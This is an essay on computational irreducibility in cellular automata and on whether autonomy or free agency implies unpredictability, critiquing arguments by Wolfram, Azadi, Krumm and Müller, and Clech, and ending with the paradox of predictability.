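The accuracy of a prediction therefore does not show whether the agent's reasons mattered. To find that out, someone has to vary the reasons, for example by giving the agent new information or a better alternative, and see whether the behaviour changes in a way that makes sense. A person who passes this test is acting for reasons, even if a scientist with a scanner could have predicted the result of each trial. Kane would still object that the person did not choose those reasons. But this objection is about where the reasons came from, and it would be just as strong against someone nobody could predict.

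## When is running a system the only way to predict it?

In the story of Jeremy Hall, a supercomputer deduces a robbery from the state of the world long before it happens. The computer has to work faster than the world does, and skipping most of the steps in between would help. Astronomers skip steps when they predict an eclipse centuries ahead without calculating the moon's position for every night until then. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, has argued since the 1980s that many processes allow no such shortcut. He calls them computationally irreducible and thinks they include the human brain.

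### A shortcut for Rule 90

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each one starts with a row of black and white cells and adds a new row underneath at every step. The colour of a new cell depends only on the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the eight assigned colours form a binary number, which is the rule's name.

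| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a new cell is black when exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. Pascal's triangle works in a similar way. Each number in it is the sum of the two above, so it is odd when exactly one of those two is odd. Starting from a single black cell, Rule 90 therefore produces Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black and the even ones in white. After $n$ steps, the cell $k$ places to the right of the centre is white if $n+k$ is odd. Otherwise its colour is

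$$\binom{n}{(n+k)/2} \bmod 2.$$

We can find out whether this enormous number is odd without calculating it. By a theorem of Édouard Lucas, $\binom{n}{m}$ is odd exactly when $n$ has a 1 in every binary place where $m$ has a 1. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) applies this theorem to several automata.

At step 1,000,000, $n$ is 11110100001001000000 in binary. For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre, $m$ is half of 1,048,576, which is 524,288, or a 1 followed by nineteen zeros in binary. The first digit of $n$ is also a 1, so the cell is black. For the cell two places further right, $m$ is 524,289, which ends in a 1 in binary. Since $n$ ends in a 0, that cell is white. Because $n$ contains seven 1s, exactly $2^7 = 128$ values of $m$ pass the test, so 128 of the row's 2,000,001 cells are black. Running the rule to reach this row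 would take about a trillion cell updates.

### Rule 30's centre column

Rule 30 looks no more complicated than Rule 90. If the three cells above are $p$, $q$ and $r$, the new cell is $p + q + r + qr$, modulo 2. Only the term $qr$ distinguishes this from Rule 150, which has a shortcut much like Rule 90's. Under Rule 30, a single black cell grows into a pattern with stripes on the left and apparent disorder on the right. The column directly below the starting cell begins 1101110011 and continues to look like a series of coin tosses.

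Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the $n$th cell takes at least on the order of $n$ units of work. The column did not start repeating in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 were black. Wolfram had also tried statistical tests and neural networks, but neither gave him a way to predict the column.

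All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to *Rule 30* on the website of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an amateur research project. There has been some progress on the first. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) shows that no column ever settles on one colour for good, but no one has yet ruled out a column that ends up alternating between black and white.

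Some parts of the pattern have shortcuts. By Nersissian's formulas, the eighth diagonal line of cells from the right-hand edge repeats every 32 steps. Since 1,000,000 is a multiple of 32, the cell on that diagonal at step 1,000,000 is white, as it was at the start. But the periods grow with depth, and the 54th diagonal repeats only every 4,194,304 steps. The centre column crosses onto a deeper diagonal at every step, so the repetition within each diagonal doesn't help predict it.

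### A definition of irreducibility

A process can be irreducible even if someone can reach its $n$th state without going through all the earlier states. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye explain why in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Someone could run a slightly altered version of the process and correct only the final state. This method never passes through the true earlier states, but it saves no work. A definition of irreducibility that ruled out such methods would therefore be too strict.

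Their definition allows for such disguises. Let $f(n)$ be the state after $n$ steps. One way to compute it is to produce $f(1), f(2), f(3)$ and so on in order, and $T(n)$ is the time the most efficient program of this kind takes. Another program *approximates* this procedure if, on its way to $f(n)$, it writes down pieces of data $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_{n-1}$ in order, and a single fixed translator can turn each $r_i$ into $f(i)$ in a time $F(i)$. The translation must be cheap compared with the average cost of a step:

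$$\frac{F(n)}{T(n)/n} \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The process is irreducible if every program that computes $f(n)$ for all $n$ approximates the step-by-step procedure. Any such program must in effect compute the earlier values too.

It follows that no program can compute an irreducible $f$ more than a constant factor faster than the best step-by-step simulation. Adding the translator to any program that computes $f$ makes it also print each $f(i)$ as it goes. This adds very little running time, and the result is a step-by-step simulation, which cannot be faster than the best one. The original program therefore cannot be much faster than the best simulation either.

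Wolfram's third prize question asks only whether computing the $n$th cell of Rule 30's center column takes at least about $n$ units of work. Running the rule directly takes about $n^2$ cell updates, and Wolfram expects that known regularities in the pattern could reduce this. Proving this lower bound would be a major achievement, but it would not by itself show that simulation is the best method.

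The definition also applies only to programs that work for every $n$. Like undecidability, irreducibility doesn't apply to a single outcome, because some program prints that outcome without computing anything else.

### Why irreducibility is hard to prove

Proving that a process has no shortcut requires ruling out every possible program, including those that use mathematics nobody has thought of yet, whereas a single program can prove that a shortcut exists. For example, until the 1990s people assumed that finding the $n$th digit of π required computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to calculate a binary digit on its own, although even this method takes at least on the order of $n$ steps.

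AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported a more dramatic case from October 2026, in which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Computer scientists had based many other results on this conjecture, which held that no algorithm solves a standard family of logic puzzles much faster than an exponentially long search.

Mathematicians can prove that some problems are hard. The time hierarchy theorem, for instance, shows that some functions can be computed in about $n^2\log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$. Its proof constructs such functions using a diagonal argument like the one in the halting problem. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine very much, because everything the machine runs would speed up too, including these functions. Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation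 if given a suitable starting row. But its universality relies on carefully designed starting rows, so there might still be a shortcut for predicting what it does from a single black cell.

For problems that people did not design to be hard, most known lower bounds on running time are little more than the time needed to read the input. In his January 2026 essay *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram calls the question of whether a faster program exists "fiendishly difficult to answer" and proposes studying it by experiment. The most famous case is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, Maier (2026) notes that this question is still open and that three proven barriers rule out whole families of techniques for settling it.

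Progress on lower bounds is possible, however. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the conjecture as long considered a warm-up for the bigger question. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed like the determinant of an $n \times n$ table of numbers but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of $n$. This bound is still far below the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method uses.

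Rule 30's irreducibility is still a conjecture. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30, Rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers as candidates, but prove none of them irreducible. Forty years of failed attempts to find a shortcut for Rule 30 are decent evidence, though the exponential time hypothesis once had similar evidence. The claim that a brain or an AI agent is irreducible has much weaker support, because nobody has written down the function $f$ it refers to.

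### Wolfram's account of free will

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram uses irreducibility to explain how people can seem free although their nerve cells follow definite laws. He strongly suspects that the behaviour of a whole brain corresponds to an irreducible computation. If so, the only way to find out what someone will decide is to go through essentially the same computation. He believes the will appears free because of this gap between simple rules and the work needed to find their consequences. Seth Lloyd makes a related argument about how long an agent needs to predict its own choices.

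Wolfram says that in practice people call a system free mainly because they cannot readily predict it. He thinks that if they could, this would show that its behaviour was determined and so not free. He accepts that by this standard one might say that a cellular automaton "just decides to do this or that".

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, seems right to object that appearing free is not the same as being free. A conjuror's audience can't work out how a coin vanished, which explains why the trick looks like magic but does not make it magic. Wolfram often writes only of "apparent" freedom, and his account plausibly explains that appearance. But irreducibility is not enough for actual freedom, because Rule 30's centre column is as hard to predict as any person and has no goals, no reasons and no options to weigh. Most theories of free will that philosophers defend don't require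 irreducibility either, since they allow a free choice to be predictable.

Wolfram suggests that people hold young children and animals less responsible because their computations are less sophisticated. But under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, very simple systems can perform computations as sophisticated as those of any system. By that measure, Rule 110 is as sophisticated as an adult, and a child probably is too. Something else must explain why we blame adults and not children, and a natural candidate is the ability to understand and respond to reasons.

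### Wolfram on AI

In his 2023 essay on how ChatGPT works, Wolfram describes a trade-off between capability and trainability. The more fully a system uses its computational power, he argues, the more irreducible its behaviour will be and the harder it will be to train, because training a neural network means finding regularities in data and an irreducible process has few. His own failure to train a network on Rule 30 is consistent with this. The same reasoning suggests a trade-off between computational power and predictability, because an observer can't skip any of the computing steps of a system that makes full use of them.

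But power in this sense is different from the ability to achieve goals. Rule 30 may use every one of its steps and still achieve nothing. For an agent that pursues goals, such as the chess champion, greater ability may even make the final result easier to predict.

Wolfram's more recent writing is less concerned with prediction. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026), he says he finds AI most useful in mathematics for searching existing knowledge and connecting results from different places. He adds that nobody yet understands scientifically how language models represent these ideas, and he thinks choosing which questions to ask still takes human imagination.

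### Simpler descriptions of irreducible systems

Even if a process has no shortcut to its exact state, there may be a shortcut to a summary of it. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), looked for such summaries among the elementary automata. They divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and choose a projection $P$, which replaces each block with a single new cell. Then they look for a new rule $g$ that governs the new cells. If $f$ is the original rule, the two must agree for every row $x$:

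$$P\big(f^{N}(x)\big) = g\big(P(x)\big).$$

On the left, the original automaton runs for $N$ steps and is then summarised. On the right, the summary comes first, and the new automaton runs on it for one step. If both always give the same result, the new rule predicts the summary exactly, without the details.

The fine detail of Rule 146 usually looks random, but a coarser description of it is easy to predict, as a reader can check by hand. The rule turns a cell black only below 111, 100 or 001. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells in the row above, so a black block after three steps requires nine black cells at the start, which is three black blocks side by side. Taken three steps at a time, the blocks therefore follow Rule 128, in which a block is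 black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Rule 128 is trivial to predict because every black region loses a block from each end at each step until it disappears.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. Rule 110 is among the 240, and *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that it becomes a much simpler, predictable system. Rule 30 is one of the 16 exceptions.

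The figure of 240 overstates how much coarser rules help with prediction. The coarser rule may be no easier to predict than the original, as Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge. For example, keeping every second cell of Rule 90 and looking at every second step gives Rule 90 again. A summary that is easy to predict may also leave out whatever the observer cared about. Once all the blocks in Rule 146 are white, the summary is accurate but gives almost no information about the individual cells.

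An uninformative summary can still be useful to someone who wants a guarantee. In Rule 110, the pattern 01010 may be present in the starting row, but it can never appear in a later one. Any five cells depend on seven cells in the row above, and none of the 128 possible combinations of those seven produces 01010. Rule 110 can run any program, and no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behaviour, but this guarantee can be proved by hand.

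The same trick fails for Rule 30 because every pattern has a possible predecessor. Given any target pattern, one can choose the two rightmost cells of the row above freely, then work out the rest from right to left. Some facts about the rule can still be proved. Condrey's theorem holds for all time, and its proof does not require predicting the centre column.

### Running a copy

A copy of an irreducible system can predict what the system will do, even though no shortcut can. If a program takes ten hours, running it on a computer ten times as fast will give the result nine hours early. A copy that is no faster also works if it gets the same inputs and a head start.

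The copy also needs the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices. For many years, Mathematica generated random numbers with a version of Rule 30, and Wolfram reports that no user ever found a real pattern in them. Yet anyone with the starting row could have reproduced every number. In practice, the copy has to match the original very closely, because some parallel computers add numbers in a varying order, and the small rounding differences can change a later choice.

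Copying is not an option for people. Nobody can duplicate a brain, and if Aaronson's speculation about quantum states is right, nobody ever will. Software is easy to duplicate, so an AI agent may be irreducible and still be exactly predictable to whoever holds a copy. (This leaves open whether the agent has what philosophers might call computational sourcehood, since the copy goes through the same inner steps.)

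The owner of a copy of an agent usually doesn't know what inputs the agent will receive. If the agent answers a company's email, for example, the owner can give the copy any message and see the exact reply, but cannot know which messages customers will send tomorrow. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical. If each of twenty messages could be any of ten kinds, there are $10^{20}$ sequences to try. The agent's replies also affect what customers write next, so forecasting the whole day would require a good model of the customers too.

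## Has it been proved that autonomy implies unpredictability?

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, although a table with eight entries defines it completely. Azadi claims to have proved the much more general result that every autonomous system is undecidable and, from some starting points, also irreducible, but the proof fails at several steps. Two other formal attempts are more careful. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, ask whether anyone can predict an agent without recreating it, and leave the question open. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, proves a valid theorem, but his definition of agency already contains much of the unpredictability he derives from it.

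### Azadi's argument

Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- Internal state independence: it has internal states that its immediate inputs do not wholly determine.
- Generative decision-making: its own internal logic helps to produce its actions, so outside stimuli do not fully fix them.
- Effective environmental coupling: it can read from its environment and write to it.

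He stresses that this definition does not presuppose any particular computing power. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Take a universal Turing machine. Let the agent's internal states stand for the machine's states, let the agent's decision-making follow the machine's rules, and let the environment serve as the tape. The agent can now run any program, which makes it "Turing-complete".
2. Start the agent on an encoded version of some program. The agent will reach a certain internal state if and only if that program halts. No algorithm can tell which programs halt, so no algorithm can tell from every starting point whether the agent will reach that state.
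3. Since the question is undecidable, there must be starting points from which nobody can predict the agent much faster than by running it.

### A heating controller that meets the definition

A heating controller that switches on below 19°C and off above 21°C seems to meet all three conditions with a single bit of memory. It reads a thermometer and warms a room. Between those temperatures it stays on or off as before, so at 20°C its action depends on its stored state and is not determined by its immediate input.

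Nothing about this controller is undecidable. If the room has finitely many possible temperatures and follows a fixed rule, an algorithm can work out every state the controller and the room will ever reach. Azadi notes in the proof that such questions are decidable for machines with finitely many states.

Azadi might reply that the controller never does anything new, since he describes generative decision-making as a source of "novel behaviors". But if no finite machine can do anything new, the definition presupposes computing power after all.

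The argument goes wrong at the step to Turing-completeness. Azadi writes a universal machine's rules into the agent's decision-making, which shows only that *some* agents that meet the definition are universal. Fitting one vehicle with wings and an engine would likewise not show that all vehicles can fly. He needed to show that an arbitrary autonomous agent can run any program. Azadi also gives a proof by contradiction, but it depends on the earlier claim that the agent is universal.

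He also assumes at this step that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. The controller cannot, so it is not a counterexample to the claim about Turing-completeness. But Azadi drops the assumption when he states his main result, that autonomy implies undecidability, and the controller is a counterexample to that result. If he restored the assumption, the theorem would apply to very little, because people cannot achieve arbitrary goals and no machine can correctly answer every question about which programs halt.

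Another problem is that Azadi's undecidable question is about the agent and its environment together, and in his construction the environment supplies the unlimited tape. Suppose we put a doorbell in a room with an idealised universal computer. Whether the computer halts on an arbitrary program is then an undecidable question about the doorbell and its environment, but the doorbell is not autonomous. Undecidability therefore can't serve Azadi's purpose of distinguishing autonomous systems from others. If the agent and its environment are both finite, the question is decidable. Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unbounded resources, which real systems lack.

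It has been proved, more weakly, that no algorithm can answer every question about what certain idealised agents will eventually do, because those agents are universal computers. The same is true of other universal computers, including Rule 110, a cellular automaton that has no goals.

### From undecidable to irreducible

Azadi derives irreducibility from the false claim that, for some starting states, the question about the agent's future "is undecidable". Each starting state raises only one yes-or-no question, and a single question cannot be undecidable, as Poonen (2012) notes in *Undecidable problems*.

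A single statement can be undecidable in a different sense, when a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) cites a theorem that every suitable set of axioms leaves infinitely many cases of an undecidable problem unsettled in this sense. Azadi could fill his set with these cases, but its members would then depend on the choice of axioms, and anyone could still calculate what the agent will do at any given step.

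Azadi then argues that a fast predictor would make the undecidable question decidable, but it would not. One could use the predictor to check the agent's state at step 1, step 2 and so on until the property turned up. This procedure would find every "yes" but could never confirm a "no", because the property might still turn up later. Running the agent gives the same result, only more slowly. Azadi's argument therefore does not reach a contradiction.

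Some undecidable systems are also easy to predict quickly. One example is a universal machine that pauses between steps, with each pause twice as long as the one before. The pauses do not affect whether it ever halts, so that question remains undecidable. But by its millionth tick the machine has taken only about 20 real steps, so anyone who skips the pauses can find its state at that tick almost immediately.

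Azadi separately claims that every autonomous system can at least *perform* irreducible computations, because it can simulate Rule 110. He credits Matthew Cook and Wolfram with showing that Rule 110 is irreducible, but Cook proved only that it is universal. An ordinary laptop can also simulate Rule 110, so we would learn little about autonomy even if the claim were true.

### Azadi's formula for irreducibility

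Azadi defines irreducibility with a formula that almost nothing satisfies. The formula uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity. For two strings of symbols $x$ and $y$, $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ (the standard definition, as in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019)). A process $P$ is irreducible, according to Azadi, if there is a constant $c$ such that for almost all inputs $i$,

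$$K(P(i) \mid i) \;\ge\; \text{Time}_P(i) - c,$$

where $\text{Time}_P(i)$ is the number of steps $P$ takes on $i$.

The left-hand side cannot keep growing. One way to produce $P(i)$ from $i$ is to run $P$, so the shortest program for doing so is at most as long as $P$ itself plus some fixed overhead $d$:

$$K(P(i) \mid i) \;\le\; |P| + d.$$

*Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives a similar bound for deterministic computation in general: the complexity of the output is at most that of the input plus that of the program, plus a constant. Combining the two inequalities gives

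$$\text{Time}_P(i) \;\le\; |P| + c + d.$$

A process can therefore satisfy Azadi's definition only if it finishes within some fixed number of steps on almost all inputs, which is nearly the opposite of what he intended. For example, finding the millionth cell of Rule 30's centre column by running the rule takes about a trillion cell updates. The output is one black or white cell, which a very short program can print, but Azadi's formula would require the shortest such program to be about a trillion bits long.

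The formula wrongly equates the length of a program with its running time. A short program can run for a very long time. Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity does count running time, but it adds only the logarithm of that time, so a trillion steps would add about 40 bits.

The same confusion affects Azadi's claim that irreducible systems keep generating new information. He says a complete record of such a system's history gains a constant amount of incompressible information with every step, even if the system is deterministic. But anyone can reconstruct the record from the starting state, the rule and the number of steps. Only the number of steps grows, and writing a million in binary takes 20 bits. *Differential information theory* (2021) derives a logarithmic limit of this kind for the information a deterministic program generates while it runs. An observer who has not done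 the calculation may still learn something from watching the system, but Kolmogorov complexity does not measure that.

### Azadi on artificial intelligence

Azadi states, within one of his definitions, that AI systems cannot have genuine agency however complex they are, and he says that the biologist Johannes Jaeger has conclusively demonstrated this. But if undecidability were the mark of autonomy, some AI systems would be obvious candidates, since a program with enough memory can simulate any other.

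Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives three reasons for doubting that algorithms can be agents. Organisms build and maintain their own bodies, which gives them a goal of their own, to stay alive, whereas people supply an algorithm's goals. Organisms also lack the separation between software and hardware that computers have. Finally, organisms face a world where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms work only with well-defined data. None of these reasons involves undecidability. If Jaeger is right, agency depends on features such as self-manufacture, and a system can have the undecidability in Azadi's theorem without being an agent.

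Azadi concludes that AI safety should rely on external controls and on "rigorous verification of their algorithmic behavior", so he does not think his theorem makes AI systems impossible to verify. But his argument for undecidability applies to any universal program, whether or not it is a genuine agent. If undecidability prevented verification, denying that AI systems are agents would not make them verifiable.

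### The cook and the safe

Azadi also describes agents as having "computational sourcehood", which means, among other things, that no algorithm can predict the agent accurately without preserving the essential features of the agent's own computation. As he states it, nothing with a finite life has this property, because a list of everything the agent will ever do would predict it accurately while preserving none of those features. Such a list exists mathematically even if nobody could write it down in time. The idea comes from the physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller, who found it much harder to define.

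The argument starts with a thought experiment. John is a talented and emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he makes pho in memory of his travels in Vietnam. Suppose physics is deterministic, and one night scientists make a perfect scan of John and his apartment. They lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer, which then simulates the apartment until John chooses his breakfast.

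In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, Krumm and Müller describe two possible endings. If the computer finishes before breakfast, the scientists can show John that they knew about the omelette before he had thought of his wife. If it finishes later, they open the safe in front of him and tell him that only his physical state the night before affected what happened inside it, so his thoughts that morning made no difference to his choice.

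Krumm and Müller argue that John is equally free in both cases. He might worry that a computer could arrive at the omelette without his feelings about his wife. If that threatens his freedom, it still does when the computer takes a week. This seems right. An early prediction gives other people power over John, since they could buy up all the cranberries, for instance, but it does not make the choice any less his. If so, Wolfram's account of free will has the wrong focus, because it depends on whether a prediction can be quick.

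For Krumm and Müller, it matters more whether the simulation had to contain something that corresponds to John's thoughts and feelings. If an unrelated method would normally give the right answer, John has reason to worry. A nurse can likewise predict that a sleepwalker will get up at two without considering his reasons. But if every successful simulation must include a counterpart of John's grief, the scientists are wrong to say that his thoughts made no difference. Krumm and Müller suggest identifying John with the pattern of his thoughts and feelings instead of the particular matter in his head, which would mean that he makes the decision in the safe as well as in the kitchen.

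A process has computational sourcehood if anyone who reproduces its behaviour must typically reproduce its relevant inner steps, however long that takes. Computational sourcehood is therefore compatible with perfect prediction. If John has it, scientists can predict what he does and he is still the source of it.

### Does every universal machine simulate step by step?

To make the idea precise, Krumm and Müller treat John as a Turing machine $T$ and the computer in the safe as a universal machine $U$. Given a description $p_T$ of $T$ and an input $x$, $U$ produces the same output as $T$. They conjecture that for a large class of machines $T$, *every* universal machine must, on most inputs, go through copies of $T$'s successive states.

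Textbook universal machines do work like this. One by Frederick Hennie keeps a list of $T$'s rules on its tape. It looks up the rule for $T$'s current state and symbol, carries it out, and starts again. After each round, an observer can read off exactly what state $T$ would be in. Write $C_T(x,t)$ for the complete state of $T$ after $t$ steps, including its tape, and $\tau(t)$ for the time at which $U$ has finished imitating step $t$. Then

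$$C_T(x,t) = \varphi\big(C_U(p_T x,\, \tau(t))\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is a "decoder", a simple function that extracts $T$'s state from $U$'s.

In the first version of the conjecture, such a decoder exists for every universal machine $U$ and every machine $T$. Krumm and Müller refute this with a wasteful machine. Given an input of length $\ell$, it computes the $2^\ell$th prime number on its work tape and halts without output. For an input of 20 symbols, that is the 1,048,576th prime. One can build a universal machine that recognises the wasteful machine's description and halts immediately, giving the correct empty output without computing any primes. Adding unused internal states to the wasteful machine gives infinitely many more counterexamples.

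The obvious response is to weaken the conjecture, as Krumm and Müller did in 2021, first to cover infinitely many machines and then a "sufficiently diverse" set of them. In 2023 they referred to a large class that excludes trivial or extremely inefficient machines, but did not define it exactly.

They then had to say which decoders count as simple. If the only permitted decoder is one that changes nothing, a machine can simulate only machines that are practically identical to it. But if any computable decoder is allowed, their clock, which ignores its input and just adds a mark to its tape at every step, simulates every machine. A decoder can count the marks, run $T$ for that many steps itself, and present the result as the state that the clock was "simulating". Limiting the decoder's running time does not solve this, because the decoder can run one step of $T$ for each mark it reads.

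Simple decoders also miss some real simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that imitates $T$ step by step but keeps almost all of $T$'s working memory encrypted, using a key that takes exponentially long to compute. It clearly goes through $T$'s steps, but no simple decoder could read them. (Their argument for this is informal and relies on three explicit assumptions.)

In the final version, Krumm and Müller require the decoder to preserve structure instead of being simple. If two states of $T$ are close together, for example because they differ in only one symbol, the matching states of $U$ should be close together too. Hennie's machine meets this requirement. The clock does not, because a tiny change to $T$'s state may correspond to a very different input or number of marks. But Krumm and Müller have no general definition of "close", so the conjecture is not yet precise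 enough to prove or refute. They suspect that finding a definition may require more abstract mathematics.

Even a proof would not show that agents are special. Krumm and Müller expect a large variety of computational processes to have sourcehood, probably including many that have no goals. They reasonably present sourcehood as one aspect of free agency. With a proof, John could answer the scientists who told him that his thoughts made no difference, but the proof would not explain why he is an agent.

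### Clech's substantive agency

Jérôme Clech, a colonel in the French Air and Space Force who also does academic research, argues in the opposite direction from Azadi. He begins with a definition of agency and derives that agents are hard to predict. Suppose again that Ana is in a café choosing between tea and coffee. For her choice to be an act of "substantive agency", it must meet these conditions:

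- Plurality: at least two options are consistent with the situation.
- Causal openness: the complete causal situation before the act does not force the option she takes.
- Non-pointing: before the act, no exact prediction of it is available to Ana or to anything in informational contact with her decision.
- Actualisation: the act makes one definite option real.
- Sourcehood: the result comes from the agent, not from outside interference or a random device.

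Clech derives non-pointing from what he calls "singularising priority". An act has this priority if it is the first event, anywhere in the system of agent and connected observers, to settle exactly which option becomes real. If a screen in the café correctly displays "tea" before Ana orders, her order only carries out what was already settled in this sense, even if she never sees the screen and it has no effect on her. A prediction in complete isolation from the café does not count as settling it.

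For Clech, then, Ana's act loses its priority if the screen displays "tea" a minute before she orders, but not if it does so a minute after. The story of John's breakfast makes it hard to believe that this difference in timing could matter so much to whether the choice is hers.

Two further premises connect the definition to computing:

- Passive-extension invariance: adding a device that records a prediction but influences nothing does not change whether an act has substantive agency.
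- Effective deployment: any efficient prediction program could in principle run on such a device. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

The proof is short. Let $\alpha(q)$ be the option the agent takes in situation $q$, and suppose that some efficient program computes $\alpha(q)$ correctly for every $q$ in an infinite family of situations. By effective deployment, someone could install this program without influencing the agent. An exact prediction would then exist before each act, so the acts would lose their priority. But by passive-extension invariance, installing the program cannot have this effect. So no such program exists, or in symbols

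$$\alpha \notin \mathrm{FP},$$

where FP is the class of functions that efficient programs can compute.

### How much the definition already contains

The argument is valid, but its conclusion adds little to the definition and premises. The definition excludes acts that come with an exact prediction. The two premises are that a silent predictor's presence makes no difference and that any efficient predictor could be present. It follows almost immediately that acts meeting the definition have no efficient predictor. Clech is right that he has not simply defined agents as hard to predict, since he also needs the two premises. He describes the step from priority to non-pointing as an explanation of the concept, not a deep result.

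The premises are also in tension with the definition. Passive-extension invariance is plausible because a device that influences nothing seems irrelevant to whether Ana chooses freely. But anyone convinced by this has good reason to reject the definition, which allows such a device to deprive her act of its status. Clech recognises the tension and says that if an exact and passive predictor is possible, we must give up either the act's priority or the idea that passive devices make no difference. Many people would give up the priority and see no loss of freedom.

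Effective deployment is doubtful for more practical reasons. A program counts as efficient even if its running time grows with the hundredth power of the input's length, and such a program would be too slow to use. Clech concedes that the premise ignores limits on time. He also accepts that for some agents it may be impossible to add a predictor without changing what they do.

Causal openness excludes every deterministic agent from the start, however hard it is to predict. Clech says explicitly that a deterministic agent does not qualify just because its decisions take an enormous amount of computing. The theorem therefore gives compatibilists such as List no reason to think that the agents they have in mind are unpredictable. Clech does not claim to refute compatibilism, and accepts that a deterministic agent may respond to reasons and deserve praise or blame.

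### The route to P ≠ NP

Clech uses a further set of premises to derive an answer to P versus NP, the open question of whether problems with easily checked solutions are always easy to solve. Clech assumes that each completed act leaves a short record, and that a single efficient program can check these records, accepting for each situation only records of the option the agent actually took. Checking a record is then easy, but finding an acceptable one before the act must be hard, because it would amount to predicting the act. If these premises hold, some problems are easy to check but hard to solve, so P is not equal to NP.

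Clech does not claim to have settled the question, because he has not shown that any real agents satisfy all the premises. The premise about records is also very hard to combine with causal openness. The checking program is fixed, so which option it will accept in a given situation is a mathematical fact that does not depend on what Ana does. If it accepts only "tea" this morning, but she really could have ordered coffee, a coffee order would have left no acceptable record. The program would have to match an infinite series of undetermined choices, apparently by luck. Clech proves that, given such a checker, a slow program could work out every choice beforehand from the situation, by trying all possible short records until the checker accepted one. He also concedes that ordinary recordings and digital signatures would not guarantee that only the true option has an acceptable record.

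### What Clech's theorem leaves possible

Clech claims only that no single efficient program can be right every time across an infinite family of situations. His result is compatible with predictions that are very probably right, correct predictions in typical cases or in any finite number of cases, and rules of thumb that work well in practice. He adds that no finite set of observations could show that an agent lacks an efficient predictor in his sense. A friend could guess Ana's order correctly 97 times out of 100 without contradicting the theorem, which gives no reason to doubt the friend's next guess.

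## Can an agent defeat any prediction it is told?

The friend who guesses Ana's order correctly 97 times out of 100 could do much worse if he told her his guesses before she ordered. If Ana wanted to prove him wrong, she could order coffee whenever he said tea, and tea whenever he said coffee. Learning more about her would not help him. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because it seems to arise even if determinism is true and the predictor knows every fact that bears on the choice.

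### An equation with no solution

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the paradox to a few lines. A predictor must write down a number $P$, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time, say one minute to noon. At noon an agent will choose a number $A$, also 0 or 1, for example by voting no or yes in a referendum.

1. The predictor's task is to make $P = A$.
2. The agent sees $P$ before noon.
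3. An agent who sees $P$ chooses $A = \text{not-}P$.

To succeed, the predictor would therefore need

$$P = \text{not-}P,$$

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this.

Determinism may still hold. Suppose the predictor always writes 0 when it cannot find a correct answer. Anyone who knows this, including the predictor, can work out that the agent will choose 1. But if the predictor wrote 1, the agent would choose 0.

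The agent does not need free will, or even a mind. A lamp wired to two buttons is enough, and so is a short computer program that Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, prints. Its core amounts to three lines:

```
read prediction
choice = not prediction
print choice
```

Anyone can quickly prove what this program will do with each input. A system can therefore defeat every prediction people give it and still be very easy to verify.

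*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) concludes that only agents, human or not, react to predictions. This follows from its description of reactivity, in which a prediction changes an agent's beliefs and the agent then changes its behaviour to reach its goals. The three-line program defeats predictions without having beliefs or goals, so defeating predictions is not a sign of agency.

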